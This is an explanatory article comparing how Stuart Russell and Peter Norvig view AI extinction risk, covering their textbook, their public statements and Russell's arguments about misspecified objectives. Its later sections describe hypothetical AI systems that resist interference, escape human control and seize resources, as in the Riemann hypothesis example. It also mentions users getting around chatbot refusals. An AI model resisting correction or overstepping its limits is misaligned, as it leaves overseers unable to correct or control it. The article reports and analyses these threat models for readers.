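# How Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig came to differ on AI extinction risk

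## The textbook and its two authors

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the leading university textbook on AI. Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, now campaigns against what he sees as a serious risk that AI will lead to human extinction. Norvig, who spent twenty years at Google before moving to Stanford University, speaks mostly about misuse, inequality, misinformation and the need to design AI around the people it serves. People often overstate this contrast, though. In 2023 both men signed a public statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

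The textbook is Russell and Norvig's longest joint work, and it has gone through four editions since 1995. Around 2011 some 1,200 universities used it, according to the 2011 forum post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*. By 2021 the figure was about 1,500, according to *Peter Norvig* (2021), an interview from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Many AI researchers first learned the subject from it, including what little most courses used to teach about AI's dangers.

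### Two careers

Russell grew up in England and wrote his first chess program in 1975, while he was still at school. He studied physics at Oxford, earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986 and then joined the Berkeley faculty, where he has stayed. He also directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which researches how to build machines that stay beneficial to people as they become more capable. Russell (2017) recalls in *Defining Intelligence* that he started out as "a pretty straightforward techno-optimist", even though he had read plenty of science fiction about machines out of control.

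Russell first became known outside his own area of machine learning for an argument about the definition of rationality. Economists call a decision rational if it has the best expected result, and AI researchers had good reason to borrow the idea. Russell objected that no machine can work out the best action in a world of any substantial size, or even on a chessboard. He proposed looking instead for the best program that a given machine can run. A real machine has finite speed and memory, so only a finite number of programs can run on it, and one of them (or a small group of equally good ones) will do better than the rest in a given kind of environment. He called this idea bounded optimality. It has little to do with extinction, but Russell later made the same kind of argument again, that the field had agreed on the wrong aim.

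Norvig has a degree in applied mathematics from Brown University and a doctorate from Berkeley, where he also taught. He then ran the Computational Sciences Division at NASA's Ames Research Center, where his team wrote the first autonomous software to command a spacecraft. At Google he was in charge of the core web search algorithms and later, as director of research, built the teams for machine translation, speech recognition and computer vision. In 2011 he and Sebastian Thrun put their Stanford introduction to AI online, open to anyone. By Norvig's count, 100,000 people signed up and 16,000 finished. He joined Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI in October 2021 to develop teaching materials. Human-centered AI means AI designed to extend what people can do, treat them fairly and leave them in charge.

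The later disagreement may partly reflect these careers, with Russell as the theorist who worries about principles and Norvig as the engineer who has seen what systems do once people use them. But Norvig has also made a point about objectives that Russell could have made. He told Stanford HAI that students learn to maximize an objective their teacher gives them, whereas professionals have to work out the objective for themselves, and that the pressing questions in AI are now what to optimize and for whom.

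### Agents, utilities and the words for catastrophe

Most of the argument between Russell and Norvig uses a handful of terms, several of which come from their own book. The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 2021) defines an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. This broad definition covers a person with eyes and hands, a robot with cameras and motors, and a program that receives and sends files and network packets. Russell and Norvig add that people also expect a computer agent to operate by itself, persist over time, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. Much of what follows depends on how many of these further expectations a given AI system meets.

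An agent that pursues an objective needs some way to compare results. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number saying how good it is. Since actions rarely have certain results, the agent weights each number by the probability of the outcome and adds up. The total is the expected utility of the action:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose a self-driving car can take a highway or a back road. Its designers score an early arrival at 100, a late arrival at 80, and a crash at −5,000. On the highway, the passenger would arrive early, but the chance of a crash is 1 percent. On the back road, the passenger would arrive late, and the chance of a crash is 0.1 percent.

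- Highway: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−5,000) = 49
- Back road: 0.999 × 80 + 0.001 × (−5,000) = 74.92

The car takes the back road. If the designers score a crash at −1,000 instead, the highway comes out at 89 and the back road at 78.92, so the car takes the highway. Only the crash score has changed; the roads are the same, and the arithmetic is correct both times. Leaving things out of the objective altogether has cruder effects. Russell and Norvig point out that a car whose one strict goal is safety would have to stay in the garage.

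Russell calls this way of building machines, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it, the standard model. It is also used well beyond AI. Control theorists minimize a cost function, statisticians minimize a loss function, and economists maximize utility or welfare. In each case, somebody has to write the function down first.

People use the term AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, in different ways. Most use it for a system that matches human beings at nearly everything. Norvig uses it for systems that are general though flawed, and by that definition AGI already exists in outline. In a talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell reported that Norvig thinks we already have the basic template of AGI, much as the Wright brothers had the basic template of an airplane. Russell disagreed because he thinks many basic concepts are still missing. Their dispute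 is partly about what the word means. Judged by controlled flight, the Wrights' machine was an airplane, though a poor one for carrying passengers across an ocean. The term superintelligence causes less confusion. It means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task.

People also often confuse extinction risk with existential risk. Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk includes extinction, but also the permanent loss of human control or of civilization's prospects. If people lived on indefinitely under machines they could not overrule, that would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. Someone can therefore take existential risk very seriously and still think extinction is unlikely.

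### Danger in four editions

The textbook's discussion of danger goes back to David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*, which Russell describes reading in *Human Compatible* (2019). In the novel, a young literary theorist asks a panel of eminent rivals what follows if everyone agrees with them. The question confuses the panelists, who have thought mostly about beating each other. Russell realized that one could ask the leaders of AI a similar question: what if you succeed? A few years later he and Norvig started work on the textbook, and the final section of the 1995 edition is titled "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell says they pointed there to possible good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusions.

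Some of the 1995 section's wording probably survives in Russell's lecture slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, which include two passages of continuous prose. One opens with the scene from Lodge. In the other, the writers remark that nobody, "to our knowledge", has suggested that reducing the planet to a cinder would be better than preserving human civilization. They add that the futurists Edward Fredkin and Hans Moravec came close to this by suggesting that once humanity has created higher intelligences, its own preservation may seem less important. The passage ends, "Something to think about, anyway." The slides give no source for either passage, but the plural "our" and the Lodge story both fit the 1995 section. If the passages do come from it, its tone was more quizzical than alarmed.

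This agrees with how Russell remembers his views at the time. In 1994, he says, the picture looked "fairly balanced", with enormous benefits on one side and, on the other, the likelihood of mass unemployment and an obvious question about controlling anything smarter than oneself. He did not yet understand well why control would fail.

A second edition followed in 2003 and a third in 2010. Near the end of the third, in a section on the ethics and risks of developing AI, Russell and Norvig list six risks. The first five get a paragraph or two each: people might lose their jobs to automation, have too much or too little leisure time, lose their sense of being unique, or use AI systems toward undesirable ends, and the use of AI might make it harder to hold anyone accountable. The last risk gets three and a half pages, roughly pages 1037 to 1040, and a much blunter heading than before: "The Success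 of AI might mean the end of the human race".

MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, reproduces much of the passage. Russell and Norvig ask there whether AI is riskier than ordinary software, and find three places where it could go wrong:

- The system may be mistaken about the state of the world. A missile defense system might detect an attack that isn't happening and launch a counterattack that kills billions.
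- Its utility function may be wrong. Tell a machine to minimize human suffering and, since people manage to suffer even in paradise, its best course is to end the human race as soon as possible.
- Its learning may turn it into something nobody intended. The authors regard this as the most serious case, and the only one unique to AI.

Russell and Norvig illustrate the danger from learning by quoting the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. They then discuss "Friendly AI", an idea from the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for AI with a built-in desire not to harm humans. They explain that a fixed utility function is not enough, because circumstances and morals change. An all-powerful agent built in 1800 with the morals of its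 day would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But an agent that revises its own values might notice that people think it fine to kill insects because insect brains are primitive, and apply the same reasoning to humans, whose brains are primitive compared with its own. They also borrow an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, in which a program told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over all the resources of Earth to build bigger computers. They conclude that a program that can learn and alter itself needs safeguards, even if it is only meant to play chess.

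It was unusual for a mainstream textbook to discuss the end of the human race, and MIRI was openly pleased. But the discussion takes up only three and a half pages near the back of a book of more than 1,100, and much of it surveys what other people had written. It is hard to tell from the survey what Russell and Norvig themselves thought. They describe the challenge of Friendly AI as one of "mechanism design", with "checks and balances" among evolving systems. A commenter under *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* objected that Yudkowsky had not said the challenge lay there, and concluded that the two had either misunderstood him or disagreed without drawing attention to it. Another commenter thought this demanded too much precision from an introduction for students.

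Between the third and fourth editions of the textbook, Russell changed his mind about how much the risk from superhuman AI mattered. By his account, the people who took this risk seriously when the third edition came out were mostly outside the field. By 2013 he was convinced that the issue belonged in the mainstream and was possibly the most important question facing humanity. That year he organized a panel on the effects of AI at one of the field's main conferences, and in November he tried out his case on an audience of mostly retired people at an art gallery in south London.

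Pearson published the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* in April 2020, with a copyright date of 2021, and this edition changed how the book defines AI. According to the preface, earlier editions defined the goal of AI as building systems that try to maximize expected utility, with human designers supplying the objective. Russell and Norvig no longer assume that the machine has a fixed, known objective. A system may be uncertain what the people it works for really want, and must act sensibly while it learns what to maximize. In the first chapter they call the standard model, with its fixed objective, a useful guide that is "probably not the right model in the long run".

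The worry about objectives was already in the textbook in 2010, including the example of a machine that ends suffering by ending humanity. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach (4th edition) on the Alignment Problem*, a forum post from September 2020, points out that the problem now appears in the introductory material and that Russell and Norvig state it as their own view, where they had previously reported what Good, Yudkowsky and others thought.

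The same opening chapter has a section on risks and benefits. It starts with benefits, among them cures for disease and freedom from menial work. Then come risks that are already visible or look likely on current trends: autonomous weapons, surveillance and political persuasion, biased decisions about loans and parole, lost jobs, accidents in safety-critical systems, and cyberattacks. Only after these do Russell and Norvig discuss superintelligence, with what they call the gorilla problem. Some seven million years ago, an ancestral primate gave rise to two branches, one leading to gorillas and the other to humans, and today the gorillas have essentially no control over their future. If success in AI would put humans in the gorillas' position, they write, then perhaps we should stop work on it and give up the benefits. But they add that people design AI systems, so a machine that took control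 would be the result of a design failure, which engineers can try to understand in advance.

The gorilla analogy is about losing control, and gorillas still exist, so it illustrates existential risk in the broad sense but has little to do with extinction. In that respect, the famous 2020 passage is milder than the 2010 heading.

Russell and Norvig also admit that, despite their new definition, almost all the technical material in the book reflects the standard model, because almost all AI research until then had taken place within it. A student who works through all 28 chapters therefore spends most of two semesters learning to optimize fixed objectives, after learning in the first chapter that they are probably a mistake.

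There is no sign of a fifth edition, and the Global Edition that Pearson published in July 2024 is a version of the fourth. Russell and Norvig's last full joint account of their field is therefore older than ChatGPT, and their views on the systems built since then have to come from what each has said on his own.

### Who wrote which line

A jointly signed text does not show which author wrote a sentence, or how firmly the other believed it. The fourth edition also has nine contributing writers, and the acknowledgments match them to their parts, including Ian Goodfellow to the chapter on deep learning, Anca Dragan to robotics, and Michael Wooldridge to decisions among several agents. None of them has a credit for the opening chapter or the later one on ethics and safety. The acknowledgments do not list which parts Russell and Norvig each wrote. Even the contributors' credits are a rough guide,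 because Wooldridge's chapter includes assistance games, a model from Russell's research in which a machine must serve a person's preferences without knowing for certain what they are.

Most of the clues suggest that Russell contributed the textbook's passages on AI risk. He says he took the question in the title of the 1995 section from Lodge before the book existed. In a 2017 interview, he asked people to imagine themselves as gorillas. King Midas, the fourth edition's example of someone who gets exactly what he asked for, also appears in Russell's lecture slides. The book's term for the machines we should want, "provably beneficial", is a chapter title in his *Human Compatible*, which came out the year before the fourth edition. Norvig was probably content to include these passages under his name.

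It is harder to say how content a co-author was with a given paragraph. He may have let it stand because he agreed with it, because his colleague cared about it more than he did, or because a textbook ought to cover the view. The pages on bias, jobs and surveillance are not necessarily Norvig's either, even though those are the subjects he talks about now. Russell gave a whole chapter of *Human Compatible* to the misuses of AI, and placed it before the one on machines that are too intelligent.

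## What each man has said about extinction

Russell and Norvig both signed a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released on May 30, 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists them together and notes that they wrote the standard textbook on AI. It is easier to tell who signed a statement than who wrote a particular line in a shared textbook, and Norvig's signature counts against describing him as the skeptic and Russell as the believer.

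The simplest explanation for Norvig's signature on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is that he agreed with it. A clerical error is unlikely, because the organizers checked signatures by email or personal contact. Norvig may have been influenced by colleagues who also signed, including Ian Goodfellow and Anca Dragan, who both contributed to the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. But it was possible to decline, and no leader of Meta had signed when the statement came out.

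But agreeing with it committed him to rather little. The organizers wanted a short text because, they said, experts find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI. They also hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take such risks seriously. Such a text has to suit people who agree on little else, and the signers include a congressman, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the heads of several competing AI companies. The signers gave no probability, date, remedy or cause, so one may fear machines that escape human control while another fears people who use AI to design a pathogen.

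The press release is bolder than the statement, describing the signers as a historic coalition that is establishing extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. Norvig signed only the statement. But nothing in the release required him to give up his usual concerns. In it, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, named malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks and asked governments to confront the threat to human existence as well.

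### Four questions

The words "doomer" and "optimist" mostly describe a mood, and they combine four questions that a person can answer separately: whether extinction from AI is possible, how probable it is, how high a priority it is, and what policy follows.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The chance that an asteroid will end humanity in any given year is tiny, but it still makes sense to pay astronomers to look for asteroids, because looking is cheap and the loss would be total. Two people could both put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 percent, yet one might want every company to stop developing it while the other might want a careful company to hurry so that a careless one does not get there first.

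| Question | Russell | Norvig |
|---|---|---|
| Is extinction possible? | Yes | Yes, judging by his signature in 2023 |
| How probable is it? | No figure of his own; he thinks loss of control is highly probable if developers build superintelligence without solving safety first | No figure; he expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad |
| How high a priority is it? | A global priority, and the main subject of his public warnings | A global priority, judging by his signature, though he talks mostly about other risks |
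| What policy follows? | Governments should hold companies back until AI is demonstrably safe | No known policy aimed at extinction; for AI in general, mostly existing law and self-governance by companies. His view of a pause is unclear |

Russell and Norvig agree that extinction from AI is possible and that reducing the risk deserves priority. They differ most clearly on policy. Their views on the likelihood of extinction are harder to compare than most accounts suggest, because neither has given a number.

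### The number Russell has not given

Russell discussed extinction under oath on December 2, 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, accuses Altman of betraying a promise to keep the company a nonprofit. Musk's lawyers hired Russell as an expert witness at $5,000 an hour, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes the part of his testimony about extinction.

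The questioner asked whether there is any "scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on AGI extinction risk". Russell called that the right question and cited other people's estimates. He said the economist Daron Acemoglu speaks of 25 percent, but he knew of no basis for the figure beyond Acemoglu's best guess from everything he understands about the technology and the likely regulation. Russell added that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind all give numbers in this range. He also said he thinks humanity would accept a risk of roughly 1 in 100 million per year. When the questioner asked again for a reliable percentage, Russell said it was "very difficult", partly because nobody understands how these systems work.

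None of these figures is Russell's estimate of the risk. The 25 percent is Acemoglu's. The 1 in 100 million is a limit, and Russell argued that nothing the experts say gives reason to believe the real risk is close to that low. A person could accept this and still think the risk was fairly small, since even 1 in 10,000 per year would be ten thousand times the limit.

In the testimony PC Gamer quotes, Russell concluded that, given how little anyone knows about making AI systems safe, making them more capable "doesn't seem like a sensible move". This is more modest than the article's headline, which has him saying that the human race is "cooked".

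An answer Russell gave in a January 2026 interview could be mistaken, out of context, for his own estimate of the risk of extinction. He said that AI companies themselves put the chance at 10, 20, 25 or in some cases 50 percent. When the interviewer asked whether it was really as high as 50 percent, Russell said yes, then explained that Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, puts the risk somewhere between 5 and 50 percent.

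The same interview does include one percentage that is Russell's own, a gut feeling of about 25 percent. But this is his guess at the chance that the breakthroughs needed for AGI will arrive before the investment bubble in AI bursts. It says nothing directly about extinction. In the scenario that worries him most, where machines escape human control, the probability of extinction is the product of three others:

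P(extinction) = P(superhuman AI) × P(loss of control, given superhuman AI) × P(everyone dies, given loss of control)

Russell's 25 percent covers only part of the first factor, since the breakthroughs could also come after a crash. He has put no number on the second factor. But according to osna.fm's *AI Apocalypse Warning*, an English summary of an interview he gave to the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, he said in June 2026 that loss of control is highly probable if developers go on building superintelligence without aligning it with human interests, understanding it and securing guarantees of safety. He has also put no number on the third factor, the chance that loss of control kills everyone, so his statements are consistent with very different risks of extinction. If "highly probable" means 90 percent, then once superhuman AI exists, the chance of extinction by this route is 9 percent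 when the third factor is 10 percent and 81 percent when it is 90 percent.

Russell seems never to have published a probability of extinction. His argument does not need one, because it leaves AI developers to show that their systems are safe, just as the builders of a nuclear reactor must, without requiring anyone else to calculate the odds of disaster. Russell himself uses the reactor comparison when people call him a skeptic about AI, pointing out that someone who keeps reactors from exploding is not a skeptic about nuclear power. But without a number, it is harder to show that he is wrong, or by how much. When forecasters commit to 5 percent or 50 percent, others can criticize the figure and, over many forecasts, score their accuracy.

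### Roulette, a courtroom and three futures

Russell's public warnings grew blunter in 2026. On February 17, at an AI summit in New Delhi, he told the news agency AFP that the heads of AI companies were in an arms race that could wipe out humanity (NDTV, *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher*, 2026). He said that for governments to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" is "a total dereliction of duty" (Bove, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, 2026).

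Russell did not offer the odds in Russian roulette, about 17 percent with one bullet in six chambers, as an estimate of extinction risk. His complaint was mainly about governments. He told AFP that he believes every leading AI chief executive wants to "disarm", but that none can do it alone because competitors would overtake their company and investors would remove them.

He was harsher in another interview that month. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he says that almost all the leading chief executives have admitted an enormous risk to humanity, and that in private they wish they could stop. One, whom Russell does not name, told him that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case because it would get governments to regulate. Russell says that only Dario Amodei of Anthropic has publicly expressed the wish to stop. The interview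 is good evidence of what Russell believes about the executives, but only hearsay about what they believe themselves.

Musk's case against Altman came to trial that spring. OpenAI's lawyers had tried to keep Russell out of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* quotes their motion, in which they called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative" and "alarmist". The Midas Project, a civil society group that OpenAI had earlier subpoenaed, pointed out that Altman signed the same 2023 statement as Russell. The charge of hypocrisy has some force, but lawyers are supposed to discredit the other side's witness, so the motion is poor evidence of what anyone at OpenAI thinks about extinction. It is better evidence of how little the 2023 signatures settled, since Altman and Russell had agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a priority, and three years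 later Russell was testifying for Musk.

Russell's list of dangers in court was close to one Norvig might have given. Ortutay and O'Brien report that he spoke of racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and emotional attachments that lead some chatbot users into psychosis. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had told the lawyers on April 30 that Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" in front of the jury. Because of that ruling, his testimony can't show how he ranks present harms against extinction, though it does show that he takes them seriously. He still told the court that the "winner take all" struggle over AI is itself a threat to humanity.

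Russell could speak to *Der Spiegel* without a judge limiting what he said. By June 7, German news sites were carrying his warning, one under the headline *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026), or "AI expert Russell warns of the annihilation of humanity". In osna.fm's summary, Russell says that humanity is losing control of the technology and ignoring every alarm. He says that proper safeguards may take up to a decade to work out, so development has to pause in the meantime. In the long run, he sees only three possible futures: completely safe AI, no AI, or extinction.

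If the summary is accurate, that list leaves out existential catastrophes that people survive, as in the textbook's gorilla example. Russell may have qualified the point in the full conversation, or he may think that a species without control would not last. But in his shorter public remarks, he sometimes seems to use "extinction" to mean any existential catastrophe, and a reader who takes the word literally will think he is predicting something more specific than his arguments support.

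### Norvig's "gentle optimism"

Norvig made his fullest recent remarks on the subject on November 17, 2025, fifteen days before Russell's testimony, in the Digital Disruption podcast interview *AGI Is Here*. The host summed up Hinton's outlook as "we're completely screwed" and asked whether Norvig's, by contrast, could fairly be described as "gentle optimism". Norvig said he thought so, then added, "I think there's real dangers and I think bad things are going to happen". He still expects the good to outweigh the bad overall.

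Norvig added that Hinton has his own set of concerns and that others are "even farther out" on the danger side. One of them appears in the transcript as "Elliot Koski", almost certainly a garbled version of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Norvig was distancing himself somewhat from both men, but he did not say which of their arguments he rejects.

Norvig's remark that "the good will outweigh the bad" can be read in at least two ways, so it isn't clear how low a probability of extinction it implies. He may be predicting what will most likely happen, and someone who put the chance of extinction at 10 percent could make the same prediction, because it would come true nine times out of ten. Or he may be judging expected utility, in which case the chance of extinction he could accept depends on how bad he thinks extinction would be. If a future with successful AI has a utility of 100 and extinction has a utility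 of −10,000, the two balance when the chance of extinction is about 1 percent. If extinction has a utility of −1,000,000, they balance at about 1 in 10,000. Norvig was answering a podcast host's question about his mood and probably had no such calculation in mind.

The dangers he did describe are mostly ones that people bring about with AI's help. The most lethal is a pathogen. He said developers have worked hard to make chatbots refuse when someone asks how to kill a billion people, but users can get around the refusals in open-source models. He took some comfort from research by Anthropic and others suggesting that the crucial knowledge is not readily available to chatbots or search engines. But he added that a future system might not know the answer either, yet still suggest things to try from its general knowledge of biochemistry.

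A billion deaths, about an eighth of humanity, would be the worst disaster in history, but not extinction. Norvig also talks about mass death, though with a human giving the orders, so it is too simple to say that he worries about biased loan decisions while Russell worries about the end of the world.

Part of Norvig's optimism comes from comparing AI with earlier technologies. The inventors of the internal combustion engine did not foresee its pollution, and he admitted that the technology industry did a poor job of foreseeing addiction and misinformation on social media. With AI, he said, people have talked about safety from the start. Some of that early discussion was in the textbook he wrote with Russell, and much of the later discussion has come from Russell. The warnings that make Russell sound gloomy are therefore one of Norvig's reasons for hope. They are a good reason only if people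 act on them, and Russell complained in New Delhi that the executives have understood the warnings and are carrying on anyway.

Norvig also expects AI to improve gradually, with no hard takeoff, which would leave people more time to notice mistakes. He describes a future in which AI stays imperfect and some bad things happen, but people are better off on balance. Russell's list of three does not include this future. This disagreement is larger than the one over tone because it concerns whether such a future is possible at all. Norvig's examples are of technologies whose damage people survived and could then try to limit. If Russell is right about machines more capable than people, the first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it.

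### Pauses and existing law

Russell and Norvig have signed some of the same public statements about AI, but their later records are harder to compare. In January 2015, both signed an open letter supporting research to make AI robust and beneficial. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In March 2023, Russell signed another open letter, which called for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI, as eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* notes. Two months later, both men signed the statement on extinction. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a statement on superintelligence that drew almost 65,000 signatures within weeks, and the institute named Russell among the prominent signers.

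That October, in a comment that appears in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, Russell wrote that he was asking for "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Eight months later he told *Der Spiegel* that a pause was urgent and that the safeguards might take up to a decade. His tone had hardened, but the substance of his position may have changed less. If companies must show that superintelligence is safe before they build it, and showing this takes ten years, then the requirement amounts to a ten-year pause.

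It is unclear whether Norvig signed either the pause letter or the superintelligence statement. Even if he signed neither, that would be weak evidence of his views, since people leave letters unsigned for many reasons, including never having received them. He discussed the question in January 2024 on the podcast AI and You, whose host lists Norvig's feelings about "the calls for slowdown in model development" among the episode's topics. The host's description does not include what those feelings were, and it would be a mistake to infer them from the gentle optimism he expressed nearly two years later, since a gentle optimist can favor a pause, perhaps because he thinks it would work.

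Norvig has set out a general approach to governing AI. In the Digital Disruption interview, he said that existing law could already cover most of the issues, because whether an act is illegal usually doesn't depend on how it was done. Murder, for example, is illegal whatever the weapon. He allowed for exceptions, such as laws that treat a crime differently when the criminal uses a gun. He also thought that governments react more slowly than AI develops, so he did not want to rely on them alone. He said that companies should govern themselves too, and that in his experience they take this seriously, requiring employees to clear new ideas under the company's AI policies before trying them. He saw a possible role for professional societies as well.

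This is a reasonable policy for fraud or discrimination, but it would have an obvious gap for extinction. Murder law works by punishing people afterwards and deterring others, and there would be no court after an extinction. Deterrence might still restrain a person who planned to release a pathogen, but it does little about a company that sincerely but wrongly believes its system is safe. Norvig did say "most of the issues", though, and the host had asked him about Congress in general.

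The two also draw different lessons from inside the companies. Norvig has seen internal rules keep people from doing things, while Russell has heard executives say that they cannot stop. Both accounts may be true, because a review board can block a risky product but has no power over a rival company. The eWeek article cites a December 2025 report on the race to AGI by the research organization RAND and compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that everyone held back. RAND's researchers found that the incentives favor acceleration until the competitors can coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks. This finding supports Russell's decision to address governments, which can bind every company in a country at once. It does not answer Norvig's worry that governments are slow, and binding companies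 abroad would take a treaty, which is usually slower still.

Neither man seems to have publicly assessed the other's view of extinction. When the podcast host asked Norvig about his more worried peers, Hinton and Yudkowsky came up but Russell did not, although the host had mentioned him a few minutes before. Russell's closest comment on Norvig's view is his disagreement with him over whether the basic template of AGI already exists. Norvig makes the bolder claim about how far AI has come, which makes it harder to attribute his calm to a low opinion of the technology.

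## Objectives that leave out what people want

Russell and Norvig largely agree about what is hard in AI. Both think researchers have become good at building machines that optimize, and that much of the trouble now comes from the objectives people give them. They differ over how bad the trouble can get. Russell's examples tend to end with a machine that nobody can stop, while Norvig's tend to end with a system that treats people unfairly or leaves them out.

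One of Russell's examples, from slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) put online, could have come from either man. Engineers typically train image-recognition software to make as few mistakes as possible, counting every mistake the same. In Russell's example, such software labels a human as a gorilla, and its owner spends millions on the public relations disaster. Russell was probably thinking of Google, whose photo app did this to two Black people in 2015, while Norvig was a research director there.

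Suppose the software puts the chance that a blurry picture shows a gorilla at 55 percent, and a person at 45 percent. If either mistake carries a penalty of 1, "gorilla" is the better label, because its expected penalty is 0.45, against 0.55 for "person". But if calling a person a gorilla carries a penalty of 1,000, the expected penalty for "gorilla" is 450, and "person" becomes the better label. The software works equally well in both cases, but in the first the engineers gave it the wrong penalties. One can call the resulting error racial bias or the result of a misspecified objective, meaning one that leaves out or misstates something people care about. Russell's remedy is software that treats the penalties themselves as uncertain. It would label the pictures it could label safely, answer "don't know" for others, and ask people for guidance.

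### Four premises

Russell's case for taking extinction seriously needs more than a bad objective. He has made the case many times, in varying order, but most of it is in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article from October 2019 that he based on a chapter of *Human Compatible*. It comes down to four premises:

1. People will give machines misspecified objectives, because nobody can state everything that matters completely and correctly.
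2. Sufficiently capable machines will pursue those objectives on their own and resist interference.
3. People will be unable to correct such machines, or to prevent the harm they do on a global scale.
4. The machines will arrive before anyone has worked out a remedy and put it into use.

If all four are true, people will lose control of machines that are pursuing the wrong goal. That wouldn't necessarily mean extinction, but Russell thinks the result could well be catastrophic for the human race.

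The argument needs every premise. If people can still correct a machine, for example, they can notice that its objective was wrong, change it and try again. Norvig accepts something close to the first premise, so his calmer outlook probably comes from doubts about the others. He and Russell also mean somewhat different things by a wrong objective, which may also explain part of their disagreement.

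### Why a fixed objective goes wrong

The first premise is a criticism of the standard model and its fixed objectives. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces the thinking behind the model to Aristotle, who wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends. AI researchers in the 1940s and 1950s took a similar view when they defined a machine as intelligent to the extent that one can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Russell finds this definition perfectly reasonable for people, whose objectives are their own. But a machine gets its objective from somebody else, who may have described it badly, and a more intelligent machine may then do more damage.

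Russell told the physicist Sean Carroll in a 2020 podcast interview, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, that people leave a great deal out of even simple requests. A passenger who says "take me to the airport" doesn't mean "at all costs". If an earthquake has brought down the Bay Bridge, the driver should not take a 200-mile detour and arrive an hour after the flight has left, or plunge into the bay and try to swim across. The passenger also hasn't said how fast to drive, or how much risk of a crash to accept to save a few minutes. Human drivers fill in these details themselves, though passengers don't always like their choices. Russell contrasts driving with the board game Go, where the objective is to win and the rules define winning precisely.

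Russell usually illustrates the problem with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. His food, drink and family turned to gold, and in Russell's telling he died miserable and starving. Midas presumably cared about his family all along but never imagined he had to mention them. Russell also notes that when a genie grants three wishes, the third is always to undo the first two. He calls the standard model an engineering mistake because it depends on people specifying objectives perfectly, and people don't do anything perfectly.

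Russell has a mathematical argument for expecting bad results when an objective leaves out something people want. The Midas legend doesn't show how often this happens or why the results should be so bad, since Midas might have left out something trivial.

### A river and a harvest

Russell makes the argument in two sentences of *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable.

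Suppose a dry region puts a machine in charge of a river that carries 100 million liters of water a day. The machine sends x million liters to farms and leaves y million in the river, so x + y = 100. Each extra liter helps the farms less than the one before, so let the value of the harvest be √x. The water left in the river is also worth √y to people in the region, but they tell the machine only to maximize the harvest.

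- What people want is the highest √x + √y. The best choice is x = 50 and y = 50, for a total of 14.14.
- What the machine maximizes is √x. The best choice is x = 100 and y = 0, which gives the machine a score of 10 and gives people a total of 10.

With 99 million liters going to the farms, the machine's score is already 9.95. Taking the last million raises it by about half a percent, to 10, but dries up the river, and the total value to people falls from 10.95 to 10. The machine takes the water anyway because its objective gives the river no value, so even a tiny gain in the harvest is reason enough to drain it.

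*Edge instantiation*, an article on AI safety, makes the same point with a stranger example. A machine that maximizes the number of smiling faces would make each face as small as possible to fit more of them in. The article explains that the highest-scoring solutions tend to lie at an extreme, so the outcome is worse than the odd but random kind of smile one might expect if the instruction were merely ambiguous.

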